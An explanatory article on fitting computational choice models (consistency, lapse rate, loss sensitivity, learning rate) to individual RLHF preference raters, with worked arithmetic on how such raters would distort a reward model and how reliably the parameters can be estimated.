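# Fitting computational models to individual raters to diagnose distorted preference labels

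## What preference labels measure and what it means to fit a model to a rater

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of its answers. These people are raters, though many papers call them annotators or labelers. A rater usually reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to thousands of these preference labels, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

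Errors in the labels can therefore end up in the language model's behavior. Some raters click carelessly. Others may consistently favor, for example, longer answers or answers that flatter the user. Psychologists can describe how one person chooses by writing a formula with a few adjustable numbers and finding the values that best reproduce that person's decisions. If developers could use these numbers to identify the raters who distort a reward model, they could retrain those raters, give their labels less weight or send them different work. Whether the numbers are good enough for that depends first on what a label records.

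### From choices to scores

A preference label marks one response as better than another, but both may be right or both may be wrong, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Labels often omit the strength of the preference too. On an early interface at the AI company Anthropic, raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, and the developers then reduced each mark to a binary choice for training.

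The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many language models. When asked who the South African president is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. Another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The rater preferred the second answer, but the choice alone does not show whether that was because it gave the correct name, included a caution or was fuller.

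To get from choices to scores, most developers use a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen, a one-point lead gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. During training, the reward model assigns scores to the responses, and the formula converts them into a probability for the choice the rater made. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over all labels. With a one-point lead, a label contributes a loss of 0.31 if the rater chose the higher-scoring response and 1.31 otherwise. Training adjusts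 the scores to lower the average loss. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction.

### Four numbers for one rater

In this basic form the model makes all raters interchangeable. The simplest way to let them differ is to multiply the score difference by a number for each rater, the choice consistency β:

P(A over B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

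β expresses how strongly a rater's choices follow differences in score. At β = 0 the rater is tossing a coin. At a very high β the rater takes the higher-scored response every time, however slim its lead. Fitting runs the formula in reverse. Suppose someone already knew the scores, and a rater took the better of two responses, one point apart, in 88 cases out of 100. The β that makes those choices most probable is about 2. With 60 cases out of 100 it would be 0.4.

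Psychologists call β the inverse temperature, and RLHF researchers often call it the rationality coefficient. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the usual model in effect sets β to 1 for everyone, and that nobody can estimate β without some outside calibration of the scores.

A low β produces errors mainly on close calls. People also get easy comparisons wrong, because they misclick or stop reading, and the lapse rate ξ covers those cases. It is the probability of a random response that ignores the options:

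P(A over B) = (1 − ξ)σ(β(r_A − r_B)) + ξ/2

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), an early and much-cited RLHF paper, assumed a lapse rate of 10%, meaning that raters choose at random in 10% of comparisons, because human error does not fall to zero even when one option is far better. At that rate, a response that is always far worse than the alternative would still win 5% of its comparisons.

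Loss sensitivity λ comes from gambling experiments. In its simplest form, a gain of x is worth x and a loss of x is worth −λx. A coin toss that wins £4 or loses £3 is then worth 50p on average to a person with λ = 1 and minus £1 to a person with λ = 2, who will refuse it. *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters* (Pike, Board and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes loss sensitivity from risk aversion, the preference for a certain outcome over a gamble with the same expected value.

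For labels, the value of a response might be its benefit minus λ times its possible harm. A rater with a high λ would then repeatedly mark down useful but slightly risky answers. Changing λ can reverse which response the rater favors, whereas lowering β moves every probability toward 50% without changing the favorite. λ is therefore the more plausible cause when labels lean in one direction.

The learning rate α describes how a person updates an expectation Q after seeing a result:

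Q ← Q + α(outcome − Q)

The term in brackets is the surprise, and α is the share of it that the person adds to the expectation. Someone who expected 0.5 and received 1 moves to 0.55 with α = 0.1 and to 0.75 with α = 0.5. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, illustrate the rule with a player who must learn which of two slot machines pays more often. The player sees an outcome after every choice, but a rater who compares two chatbot answers ordinarily does not, so α could matter only through whatever feedback raters receive on their work. To estimate α, a developer would need a record of that feedback or a separate learning task.

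The set of parameters fitted to one person's behavior is that person's computational phenotype. *Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* (Schurr, Reznik and colleagues, 2024) describes its use in studies of brain function, child development and, above all, psychiatric illness. One study it cites found that patients with pathological anxiety were more averse to risk than healthy volunteers, but no more averse to losses. Counting refused gambles could not have separated the two. However, the review *Computational psychiatry* calls phenotyping with reinforcement learning models a weak kind, because these models describe behavior without a developed theory of the process behind it.

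People who collect labels might want the same tool because it could tell apart raters with the same agreement rate. Two raters can each disagree with their colleagues on 25% of comparisons, one because of random slips and the other because of a steady preference for cautious answers, and their β and λ might differ. The choices are already recorded, and bad labels are expensive. Lambert describes a smaller contract with a data vendor as costing about $500,000, with deliveries typically spread over six weeks, and says buyers should expect to throw out more of the early batches than of the later ones.

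### Slips, leans and differences of opinion

Raters often disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, a dataset of 12,000 response pairs, each rated by three to five people, and found diverging preferences in 24% of them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites earlier research showing that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than a quarter of the disagreements in HelpSteer2 and a similar dataset, MultiPref.

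Random error favors neither response, so it shrinks the margin between them without changing which one is preferred. If 70% of attentive raters would prefer A to B, and one label in five is chosen at random, A still wins 66% of the time.

Systematic distortion is a shift in a consistent direction away from the target. If something moves every rater's judgment 1.5 points toward B in the same example, A's share drops to 34%, and another ten thousand labels will only make the estimate of that wrong figure more precise. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue more generally in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that a reward model fits the average of raters' choice probabilities across their various states of mind. Deviations centered on the target average out as labels accumulate, but a persistent shift remains, even when raters work independently. They hypothesize that stress during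 the work causes such a shift and give a plan for testing this, but the arithmetic holds for any source. Lambert lists better-documented sources, including preferences for long answers, certain formatting and flattery, and the undue influence of a response's opening words.

Some raters read both responses carefully but want different things, such as accuracy over warmth or a short answer over a complete one. Xu and colleagues count this as legitimate variation and argue that datasets should preserve it for its own sake.

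*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into "noise", which results from human or methodological mistakes, and "signal", which results from personal beliefs and experience. Systematic distortion fits neither category well, because it has a stable pattern, like signal, but is unwanted, like noise. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) adds a distinction between systematic variation, which a model can learn, and random variation. This helps identify random slips, but it doesn't help distinguish a bias from a conviction, because a model can learn either equally well.

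### Error needs a target

A rater who prefers cautious answers out of habit and a rater who prefers them on principle may give identical labels. To call one rater's labels distorted, a developer has to say what the labels were for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can have.

In the first role, extension, raters stand in for the designers on cases the designers have no time to judge. OpenAI's researchers said they were aligning InstructGPT, their 2022 model, to their own preferences, and they screened rater applicants by how often they agreed with the researchers, with a soft cutoff at 75%. Designers who disagree with a rater in this role can overrule the label.

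Raters can also serve as evidence, either about a fact or about what a community thinks. Designers who ignore labels of this kind lose information. Coyne puts Anthropic's 2022 assistant in this category because the company let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not filter the workers by agreement.

In the last role, authority, a representative group of raters has the standing to settle a question, whether or not a correct answer exists. Coyne's example is jury learning, a method in which the developer chooses which people or groups decide what the system outputs, and in what proportions.

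A rater might regularly mark down answers that name a specific dose of a medicine, and whether those labels are wrong depends on what they are for. If the rater's job is to extend the designers' judgment, the labels are wrong whenever the designers would have preferred the answer with the dose. If the labels are evidence about accuracy, they are wrong when the dose is correct. If they are evidence about public opinion, this rater is one data point among many, and any error comes from sampling too many or too few such people. If the rater's preferences are treated as authoritative, there may be nothing to correct, provided the view is reasonable and the rater chose the label they intended.

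The appropriate quality checks depend on the rater's role. Agreement between raters is a sensible check when there is one standard to converge on, but Coyne considers it out of place when the aim is to record the spread of opinion in a population or to let that population decide. In those cases, removing outliers would discard part of what the designers set out to collect. Coyne also finds that instructions often leave the role unclear. The InstructGPT guidelines required raters to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" but did not specify by whose standard, and Coyne suspects that such vagueness explains some of the low agreement in the literature. If so, part of what looks like a trait of the rater is an effect of the instructions. Liu and colleagues make the same point on statistical grounds, arguing that before fitting a richer model, someone has to decide whether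 it should estimate an average preference, a subgroup's, an individual's or some robust compromise.

### Checking a fitted parameter

Even with a stated target, fitting software will return a β or λ for every rater, including those whose labels contain almost no information about that parameter. Psychologists use several checks and remedies for this problem.

A model is identifiable if the data could, in principle, single out one set of parameter values. In *Removal of reinforcement improves instrumental performance in humans*, the outcomes were so predictable that a change in the learning rate could offset a change in the temperature (1/β). The researchers could not estimate the two separately, so they fixed the learning rate at 0.06 for every participant and checked that other values led to the same conclusions.

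To test parameter recovery, a researcher simulates choices from known parameter values, fits the model to those choices and compares the estimates with the known values. Wilson and Collins did this 1,000 times for their two slot machines, with 1,000 choices in each run. Estimates of β were good when β was between about 1 and 10, but estimates of both β and α were worse outside that range. *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* reports a similar weakness: recovery was good except where β was very low and choices were close to random. This is a problem for diagnosing raters, because the other parameters are hardest to estimate for the most erratic raters. Wilson and Collins add that recovery is a best case, since real people do not choose by the researcher's formula.

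Test-retest reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same person the same value on two occasions. The usual measure of it is the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in the estimates that comes from real differences between people. *Does the reliability of computational models truly improve with hierarchical modeling?* (Katahira, Oba and Toyama, 2024) gives an example. If people's true values have a standard deviation of 1 and the estimation error has a standard deviation of 2, reliability is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If the error's standard deviation falls to 0.5, reliability rises to 0.8.

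A group of very similar raters will therefore show a low ICC even under precise measurement. The ICC also has a consistency version and an agreement version. If every rater's λ rose by exactly 0.5 between sessions, the consistency version would stay at 1, because the differences between raters would not change, while the agreement version would fall. The verbal grades for ICC values also vary between papers. An ICC of 0.8 is "good" on the scale that Schurr and colleagues use and "excellent" in *Test-Retest Reliability of Two Computationally-Characterised Affective Bias Tasks*.

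Hierarchical estimation fits all raters together and pulls each rater's estimate toward the group average, more strongly when that estimate is less certain. For example, suppose the group average is 1, the true values have a standard deviation of 1 across raters, and one rater's own labels suggest a value of 3. The hierarchical estimate for that rater is 2.6 if the standard error is 0.5, but 1.4 if it is 2. *Sufficient reliability of the behavioral and computational readouts* found hierarchical estimates far more reliable than separate fits.

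Katahira and colleagues explain why that gain should be interpreted with care. They simulated a population in which half the people gave imprecise data. When they fitted each person separately, the estimates correlated at 0.41 between two sessions. When the fits also used the group's distribution, the correlation rose to 0.66, largely because the imprecise people's estimates moved toward the average and had little influence on the correlation. The higher correlation does not mean that those people were measured better, and a developer may want to identify such people in a pool of raters.

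### Five tests

Pike and colleagues list four assumptions behind the use of fitted parameters in psychiatry: researchers can recover them, they are stable over time, they reflect similar processes in different tasks, and they relate to symptoms. Researchers who use a fitted parameter to diagnose distorted preference labels need to test the same assumptions, with label errors in place of symptoms. They also need to test separately whether the parameter is identifiable, because simulated data can include known scores that real labels lack.

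1. Could the labels, in principle, single out one value of the parameter, or would a different value combined with different scores predict the same choices?
2. With as many labels as one rater really gives, does a fit to simulated choices return the values that generated them?
3. Does the same rater get nearly the same value on a second occasion?
4. Does the value carry over from one task to another? Liu and colleagues note that a rater can be highly reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others, and a value from a gambling task has further to travel.
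5. Does the parameter predict errors, measured against a stated target and on fresh labels, better than simpler statistics do? Agreement with other raters is one such rival, and the average length of the responses a rater picks is another. Wilson and Collins say that in their experience modeling rarely tells researchers much when simple analyses of the behavior show no effect.

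## A worked example: how three kinds of rater would change a reward model

A user asks a chatbot how to repot an orchid. Response A covers every step but gets two details wrong. Response B is short and correct but leaves out most of what the user needs. Suppose the developers score A at 3 for merit and 1.5 for flaws, and B at 1 for merit and 0 for flaws. Their target is merit minus flaws, so A is worth 1.5 and B is worth 1, and A should lead by 0.5.

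Developers don't have numbers like these for real responses. With invented numbers, the right answer is known, so the effect of each parameter can be measured against it. Raters who share the target and have a choice consistency of β = 1 pick A 62% of the time, and a reward model fitted to many of their labels recovers the gap of 0.5.

### Raters who differ in consistency

Suppose half the labels come from raters with β = 2 and half from raters with β = 0.5. The first group chooses A 73% of the time and the second 56%, so A gets 65% of the labels overall. Fitted with β = 1 for everyone, the reward model reproduces that share with a gap of about 0.60. This overstates A's lead by a fifth but still ranks A first. Any mix of raters with β above zero would give the same order, because each of them picks A more than half the time.

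The size of the gap still matters because a reward model also ranks responses that different people judged. Suppose a third response, C, is worth 1.3, and only the β = 2 raters compare it with B. Its true lead of 0.3 becomes a fitted lead of 0.6. If only the β = 0.5 raters compare A with B, A's true lead of 0.5 becomes 0.25. The reward model then ranks C above A, although A is better. This could happen if developers send some kinds of prompt to their most careful raters. They can prevent it by assigning raters to pairs at random.

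Later training can also magnify an error in the reward gap. Developers usually train the language model to earn a high reward while penalizing it for moving away from its starting point. In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formula for the ideal result, shifting the reward gap between two responses by Δ multiplies the odds of producing one rather than the other by exp(Δ/k), where k is the strength of the penalty. With k = 0.1, the surplus of 0.10 in A's lead nearly triples the odds of A against B. Real training stops short of this ideal, so the factor is only a guide.

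### Raters who count flaws twice

A rater with a loss sensitivity of λ = 2 values A at 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 0 and B at 1. With β = 1, this rater chooses A 27% of the time. If such raters supply half the labels and undistorted raters supply the rest, A wins about 45% of the comparisons, and the reward model scores B 0.22 higher than A.

Smaller departures can also reverse the pooled order. A rater becomes indifferent between A and B at λ = 1.33. Raters with λ = 2 reverse the pooled order once they supply about 35% of the labels, or only 24% if they are also very consistent (β = 2). Selecting raters for consistency alone would therefore keep the most harmful ones.

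Collecting more labels makes the outcome worse. The table gives the chance that most of the labels for this pair favor A.

| Number of labels | All raters have λ = 1 | Half the labels come from raters with λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 45% |
| 7 | 75% | 38% |
| 101 | 99% | 14% |
| 1,001 | over 99.99% | 0.03% |

A majority vote amplifies whichever answer the average rater favors. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found this pattern in data from students who classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. People tend to miss things they rarely see. When the students knew that only 10% of the cells were cancerous, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones on average. Taking the majority of three, five or seven judgments raised the miss rate further. In conditions where the average student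 was usually right, extra judgments reduced errors.

In Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's formula, the pooled share is the undistorted share plus the fraction of labels affected times the shift in those labels. In this example, that is 0.62 + 0.5 × (−0.35), or about 0.45, however many labels there are. Hiring more people under the same conditions may not even add much precision. In an illustration with invented values, 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between members of a group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters.

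Developers often test a reward model on labels held back from training. If those labels come from the same raters, a model that prefers B will agree with 55% of them and a correct model with 45%, so the distorted model will score higher. In a related result, *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that raters didn't notice that someone had swapped their recorded preferences, and that the resulting instability affected reward models without visibly changing the standard metrics. Those labels were unstable rather than biased in one direction, but the metrics would have missed either problem.

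The distortion also affects only some pairs. Doubling the weight on flaws doesn't change the comparison when two responses are equally flawed, and the shift grows with the difference in their flaws. A rater with a high λ could agree with colleagues on most pairs and still reverse their preference on nearly every pair where one answer is fuller but has mistakes and the other is thin but correct.

This example is only arithmetic, and it assumes that some raters consistently give extra weight to flaws in text. The closest experimental evidence concerns driving. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed one group of people a video of a simulated car driving well and another group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A third group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive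 and a more cautious one. The analysis covered 46 people per group and included only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crash favored the cautious drives more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

Someone who fitted λ to these labels would probably find higher values in the crash group, even though raters were assigned to it at random. Dandekar and colleagues attribute the difference to beliefs about how well the car can drive. Whether a high λ is an error depends partly on what the trained system will be able to do. In a simulation, they used artificial preference labels to train an agent to cross a grid with cliffs. When the agent moved at random half the time, it scored −7.36 on average with labels that allowed for the random moves and −8.45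 with labels that assumed flawless control. When the agent's control really was flawless, it scored 3.47 with the labels that allowed for random moves and 7.92 with the others.

### Loss aversion in a training objective

Loss aversion is already used in language-model training, though at a different point. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) builds a training method on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people choose under risk. In that theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point. The median loss-aversion coefficient, λ, in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 gambling experiments was 2.25. KTO needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" on each response, with no comparison between responses. It matched or beat direct preference optimization, a common method that trains on comparisons, in models of 1 billion to 30 billion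 parameters.

KTO applies one weight to desirable responses and another to undesirable ones, and does not estimate λ for any rater. Both weights are 1 by default, and developers adjust them to suit the data and the task. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend that desirable examples carry between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of undesirable ones. With ten undesirable examples for every desirable one, each desirable example would therefore get a weight of 10 to 15 if the undesirable weight stayed at 1. In one set of trials, the trained model scored 52.6 on a reasoning benchmark with a desirable weight of 1, 30.5 with a weight of 0.5, and 45.3 with a weight of 2.

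These weights can greatly affect the trained model, but they are part of the training method rather than a description of the raters. Two raters who mark the same responses in the same way have the same effect on KTO, whatever their reasons. KTO's success is therefore no evidence that raters are loss-averse about text, and Ethayarajh and colleagues expect people to value text differently from money.

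They also prove a limit on what anyone can learn about λ from comparisons. Because comparisons depend only on the difference between scores, no one can tell from the labels whether the responses are gains or losses. With a reference point of 0, scores of 1.5 and 1 are both gains, and −0.5 and −1 are both losses, but each pair differs by 0.5, so the predicted labels are the same. The orchid example avoids this problem only because the developers know the merits and flaws separately.

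### Raters who learn from feedback

Suppose the company that employs the raters audits their work three times and each time rewards them for choosing the shorter answer. Each rater's expected bonus for brevity starts at 0, and each reward counts as 1. After three audits, the expected bonus is 1 − (1 − α)³, where α is the rater's learning rate. That is 0.875 for a rater with α = 0.5 and 0.271 for a rater with α = 0.1.

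The bonus goes to B, the shorter response. The fast learner now values B 0.375 above A and chooses A 41% of the time. The slow learner still values A 0.23 above B and chooses A 56% of the time. After seven such audits, the slow learner's bonus reaches 0.52, and it also values B above A. The fast learner also recovers sooner. A single audit that doesn't reward brevity cuts its bonus from 0.875 to 0.44, so it values A above B again.

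The error comes from the audit, and raters with a high learning rate (α) pick it up faster. If a developer traced the bad labels to these raters and replaced them without changing the audit, the new raters would learn the same error. The developer would also lose the raters who would gain the most from a good audit.

A field experiment by Epping and colleagues provides good evidence that feedback can shift labels. They ran it on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images in contests. The platform mixes images that need labels with images that have known answers, and it gives workers feedback on the images with known answers. In every condition, 20% of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. Among the feedback images, the share was either 20% or 50%. When it was 50%, workers missed fewer cancerous cells, and their misses and false alarms were closer to even.

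The feedback on each image was accurate in both conditions, and only the selection of images differed. Similarly, if the shorter answer happened to be better in most of the audited pairs, an audit of preference labels could teach raters to prefer shorter answers even if every verdict was correct. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites earlier research warning that the examples chosen for training or feedback can introduce a bias. Epping and colleagues observed the effect of feedback on labels by manipulating the feedback, but they did not fit a learning rate (α) to each worker, so it is an assumption that a worker's α affects the size of the shift.

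Theory suggests that learning also makes a rater's preferences harder to infer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers an observer who watches someone learn by trial and error but cannot see the rewards. If the observer knows only that the learner's average shortfall from the best choice shrinks toward zero, the observer can work out which option is best, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it is. If the learner's choices settle into the logistic pattern with a known β, the observer can also recover how much the options differ in reward. A reward model needs the sizes of these differences, and β is usually unknown. The learner in these proofs also receives the true rewards, whereas a rater under a bad audit would converge on the wrong ones.

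### What carries over from the previous item

Without feedback, α could affect the labels only if raters carried something over from one item to the next. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) tested whether a worker's label for one item predicted their label for the next, after controlling for the correct answer. In one task, workers said which of two events in a text happened first. Among workers who did not repeat one answer throughout, the odds of giving an answer were about 40% lower if they had just given it.

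Machine translation quality scores moved the other way, with a good translation slightly raising the score of the next one. The effect was weak among reliable workers and faded as they worked through a batch of 100 sentences. It was about six times as strong among workers whose scores had failed the quality checks. A rater who judged each item against an expectation built from earlier ones would score an item lower after a good one, so that mechanism could not produce the translation result at any value of α.

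Whether such effects cancel when scores are averaged depends on the order in which workers see the items. In the data Mathur and colleagues analysed, all the workers on a batch saw the translations in the same order. When they used one worker's scores, a sentence that followed a high-scoring one received, on average, 0.18 standard deviations more than a sentence that followed a low-scoring one. When they averaged the scores of 15 workers, the difference was still 0.12. Giving each worker a separate random order would turn this shared bias into noise that averages out.

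Randomizing the order does not remove the effect on any one person's scores. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), each annotator had a separate random order, yet one reported scoring texts as less subjective after a run of highly subjective ones. *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022) describes a more controlled test, in which 240 workers scored five items in all 120 possible orders. Scores for different items were close together at the start of a sequence and spread apart later, perhaps because workers were saving the extreme scores. If preference raters behave similarly, a rater's fitted β would be lower when they are new to the task than a few hours later.

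Most of these studies used scores for single items, and comparing responses side by side protects against some of the same effects. If a run of excellent responses raises a rater's standards, the rater judges A and B more harshly by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. A learned taste for brevity still affects the comparison, because A and B differ in length.

### Changing how raters express a preference

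If training can teach raters a bad habit, it might also teach them to label in the way the reward model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple game in which a vehicle crosses a grid to make a delivery. Each move subtracts a point, a coin adds one and reaching the destination adds 50. Participants learned these values, then compared pairs of short paths. Because everyone worked from the same known rewards, the researchers could separate what people valued from how they used those values to choose.

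The researchers tried to steer people toward one of two rules. Under "partial return", the better path collects more points along the way. Under "regret", it has the fewest mistakes, given what the vehicle could still achieve. For example, a winning lottery ticket is better than a losing one under partial return, but under regret, buying the ticket was a poor decision either way.

The first intervention displayed each path's partial return or regret beside it. With about 40 people in each group, both displays moved choices toward the intended rule (p < 0.01). Real developers could not do this, since they would need to know the rewards already. The second intervention taught people to calculate one of the quantities and had them practice using it. With ten people per group, training also moved choices toward the intended rule for both quantities (p < 0.01). When new groups trained in the delivery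 game and were then tested in a different game, only the partial-return training carried over. Participants in the regret group reported more trouble concentrating, and people already leaned toward regret without training, which left less room to improve.

The simplest intervention, tested with nine people per group, changed only the wording of the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" shifted choices toward partial return (p < 0.05). Asking which path reflected better decision-making did not significantly shift choices toward regret. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to encourage a third rule significantly shifted choices toward regret instead.

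Labels that fit the assumed rule better usually produced better reward functions. But training people in partial return made their labels more predictable and the learned rewards worse, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the labels not singling out the right rewards (an identifiability problem). The groups in the training and wording experiments were also very small, and the statistical tests compared individual labels, so one or two unusual people could have strongly influenced the results. The tasks involved sequences of moves, whereas most labels for language models concern a single response, where the difference between these rules largely disappears.

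Even so, people with the same information about the rewards gave different labels after a change in training or wording. A β or λ fitted to a rater's choices may therefore reflect the instructions and the screen as well as the person. In the orchid example, a developer who found λ = 2 could first check whether the guidelines told raters to treat any mistake as serious. If they did, rewriting that instruction might put A back ahead without removing any raters.

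## Estimating one consistency parameter for each rater

Statisticians were estimating the reliability of individual judges long before reward models existed. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method for cases where several doctors assess the same patients and nobody knows the right answers. It starts with a rough guess at each answer, such as the majority view, and calculates how often each doctor departs from it. It then gives more weight to doctors with fewer errors, which changes some of the answers, and repeats these steps until the estimates stop changing.

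The method estimates a separate error rate for each doctor in each true category, so it can detect bias as well as carelessness. For example, one doctor might miss 30% of sick patients but wrongly flag only 2% of healthy ones. In preference labels, the categories are usually "first response" and "second response". The error rates could therefore reveal a rater who favors whichever response comes first on the screen, but not one who favors long answers, because those appear in both positions.

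Chen and colleagues adapted the idea to comparisons in 2013. Their version of the Bradley–Terry model gives each rater a number η between 0 and 1:

P(A over B) = ησ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η)σ(r_B − r_A)

A rater with η = 1 chooses as the ordinary model predicts, a rater with η = 0.5 chooses at random, and a rater with η = 0 reverses the model's predictions. Between 0.5 and 1, this is equivalent to the lapse model with a lapse rate of 2(1 − η), so an η of 0.95 corresponds to a 10% lapse rate.

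Choice consistency (β) has a different effect from η when one response is far better than the other. A rater with η = 0.77 and a rater with β = 0.5 both choose the better response 62% of the time when it scores one point higher. When it scores six points higher, the first rater chooses it only 77% of the time, while the second chooses it 95% of the time.

Reward-learning researchers, who often call raters "teachers", have mostly worked with β. The usual model has one β per rater, but some researchers fit a related slope for each rater on a rating scale, and others set a β for each label.

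### Why only ratios are identifiable

Suppose all raters share one reward function and rater m has consistency β_m. The rater's chance of choosing A is σ(β_m(r_A − r_B)). Now multiply every score by a positive number c and divide every β by c:

(β_m/c)(c·r_A − c·r_B) = β_m(r_A − r_B)

Multiplying every score by c and dividing β by c leaves the probability of each label unchanged, because the c cancels. For example, scores of 3 and 1 with β = 1 predict the same choices as scores of 30 and 10 with β = 0.1. Collecting more labels can't show which version is right, because both make the same prediction for every future label. The value of β is therefore meaningful only once the scale of the scores is fixed.

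The ratio between two raters' βs stays the same, because c divides both of them. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata et al., 2024) builds on this fact with a method that estimates the scores and the raters' βs together. The method recovers the ratios without calibration data if the raters share the same utilities (underlying scores).

The raters' items must also be linked. If one rater judges only medical answers and another only poems, each set of scores could have its own c, and the ratio between the two raters could be anything. Two shared responses with different scores would fix the ratio, but one would not be enough because measuring a gap requires two scores. A reward model provides a looser link, since it scores medical answers and poems from the same features. The ratio then depends on whether a one-point gap means the same for poems as for medical answers.

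A negative c causes a further ambiguity, because reversing the sign of every score and every β also leaves the likelihood unchanged. In Chen and colleagues' model, reversing the scores and replacing η with 1 − η has the same effect. Researchers usually rule this out by requiring β to be zero or more. This assumes that no rater is reliably wrong, which is awkward when the aim is to find such raters.

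### Fixing the scale

The easiest remedy is normalization, in which a developer sets one rater's β, or the average of all the βs, to 1 and measures every rater against that. The developer can then tell which of two raters is more consistent, but not whether either is good, and cannot compare two pools of raters fitted separately.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) compares raters by giving them the same pair of responses. If a rater chooses the better response with probability P, then ln(P/(1 − P)) equals β times the gap in reward between the two responses. Suppose one rater chooses the better response 88% of the time and another 60%. The logarithms are 1.99 and 0.41, so the first rater's β is nearly five times the second's, whatever the gap is. A developer who knows the gap can divide each logarithm by it to get that rater's β.

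Freedman and colleagues tested this on two simulated raters with β values of 1 and 0.01, rescaling the estimates so that the larger one was always 1. Over 100 simulations, the mean squared error was 0.061, which means a typical error of about 0.25, nearly all of it in the smaller estimate. They call the procedure accurate, but while it could separate a consistent rater from a nearly random one, it could not reliably tell a β of 0.01 from a β of 0.2. Using it on people would be harder, because estimating P means asking the same person about the same pair many times, and people remember their earlier answers.

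Another remedy is a calibration task with known rewards. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) imagine giving people a reward function and asking them to give feedback as if it were their own. Because the rewards are known, the β that best fits the answers has a definite scale. In their simulations, five answers for each of four reward functions were enough for the fitted β to work almost as well as the true one.

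As Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge, this assumes that researchers can "incept" a reward function into someone's head. For text, the nearest equivalent might be a marking scheme that awards a point for each correct step and deducts one for each mistake. A rater's β on that task would measure how well they apply someone else's values. This is useful if raters stand in for the designers, but less useful if the designers want the raters' own opinions.

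### How many labels one estimate needs

Even with known rewards, an estimate from a few dozen labels is rough. If the gap between the responses is g and the rater chooses the better one with probability p, the standard error of β after n comparisons is approximately

1/√(n × g² × p(1 − p))

With a gap of 1 and a true β of 1, p is 0.73 and p(1 − p) is 0.197. After 50 comparisons the standard error is 1/√(50 × 0.197), or about 0.32, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.6. Halving the standard error takes four times as many comparisons, so it falls to 0.16 after 200.

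The size of the gap matters as well. This table gives the standard error for a rater with β = 1.

| Comparisons | Gap of 0.5 | Gap of 1 | Gap of 2.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 200 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Close pairs are uninformative because even a consistent rater is nearly guessing. Very easy pairs are also uninformative because almost everyone gets them right. The best gap for measuring a rater with β = 1 is about 2.4, where the rater is right 92% of the time. For a rater with β = 3, the best gap is 0.8, so no single set of pairs is ideal for every rater.

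Whether a standard error of 0.32 is acceptable depends on how much raters differ. If their true βs had a standard deviation of 0.3, reliability would be about 0.47 with 50 comparisons per rater and 0.78 with 200. With 50 comparisons each, a developer could not confidently tell a rater with β = 1 from one with β = 0.5, because the difference of 0.5 would be only slightly larger than its standard error. With 200 each, the difference would be 2.3 times its standard error.

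These are best cases. Real scores come from a reward model, and random errors in the scores usually pull the fitted β toward zero. If the reward model was trained on the same rater's labels, the fitted β can instead be too high, because the scores partly reflect that rater's mistakes.

### Choosing which rater to ask

Much of the work on rater-specific β concerns who should judge each comparison. In *The Expertise Problem*, Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) trained a simulated two-legged figure to walk using four simulated raters, each consistent only in one region of the task. The figure earned an average reward of 259 when a random rater judged each comparison, and 890 when the rater with the highest β for that comparison judged it.

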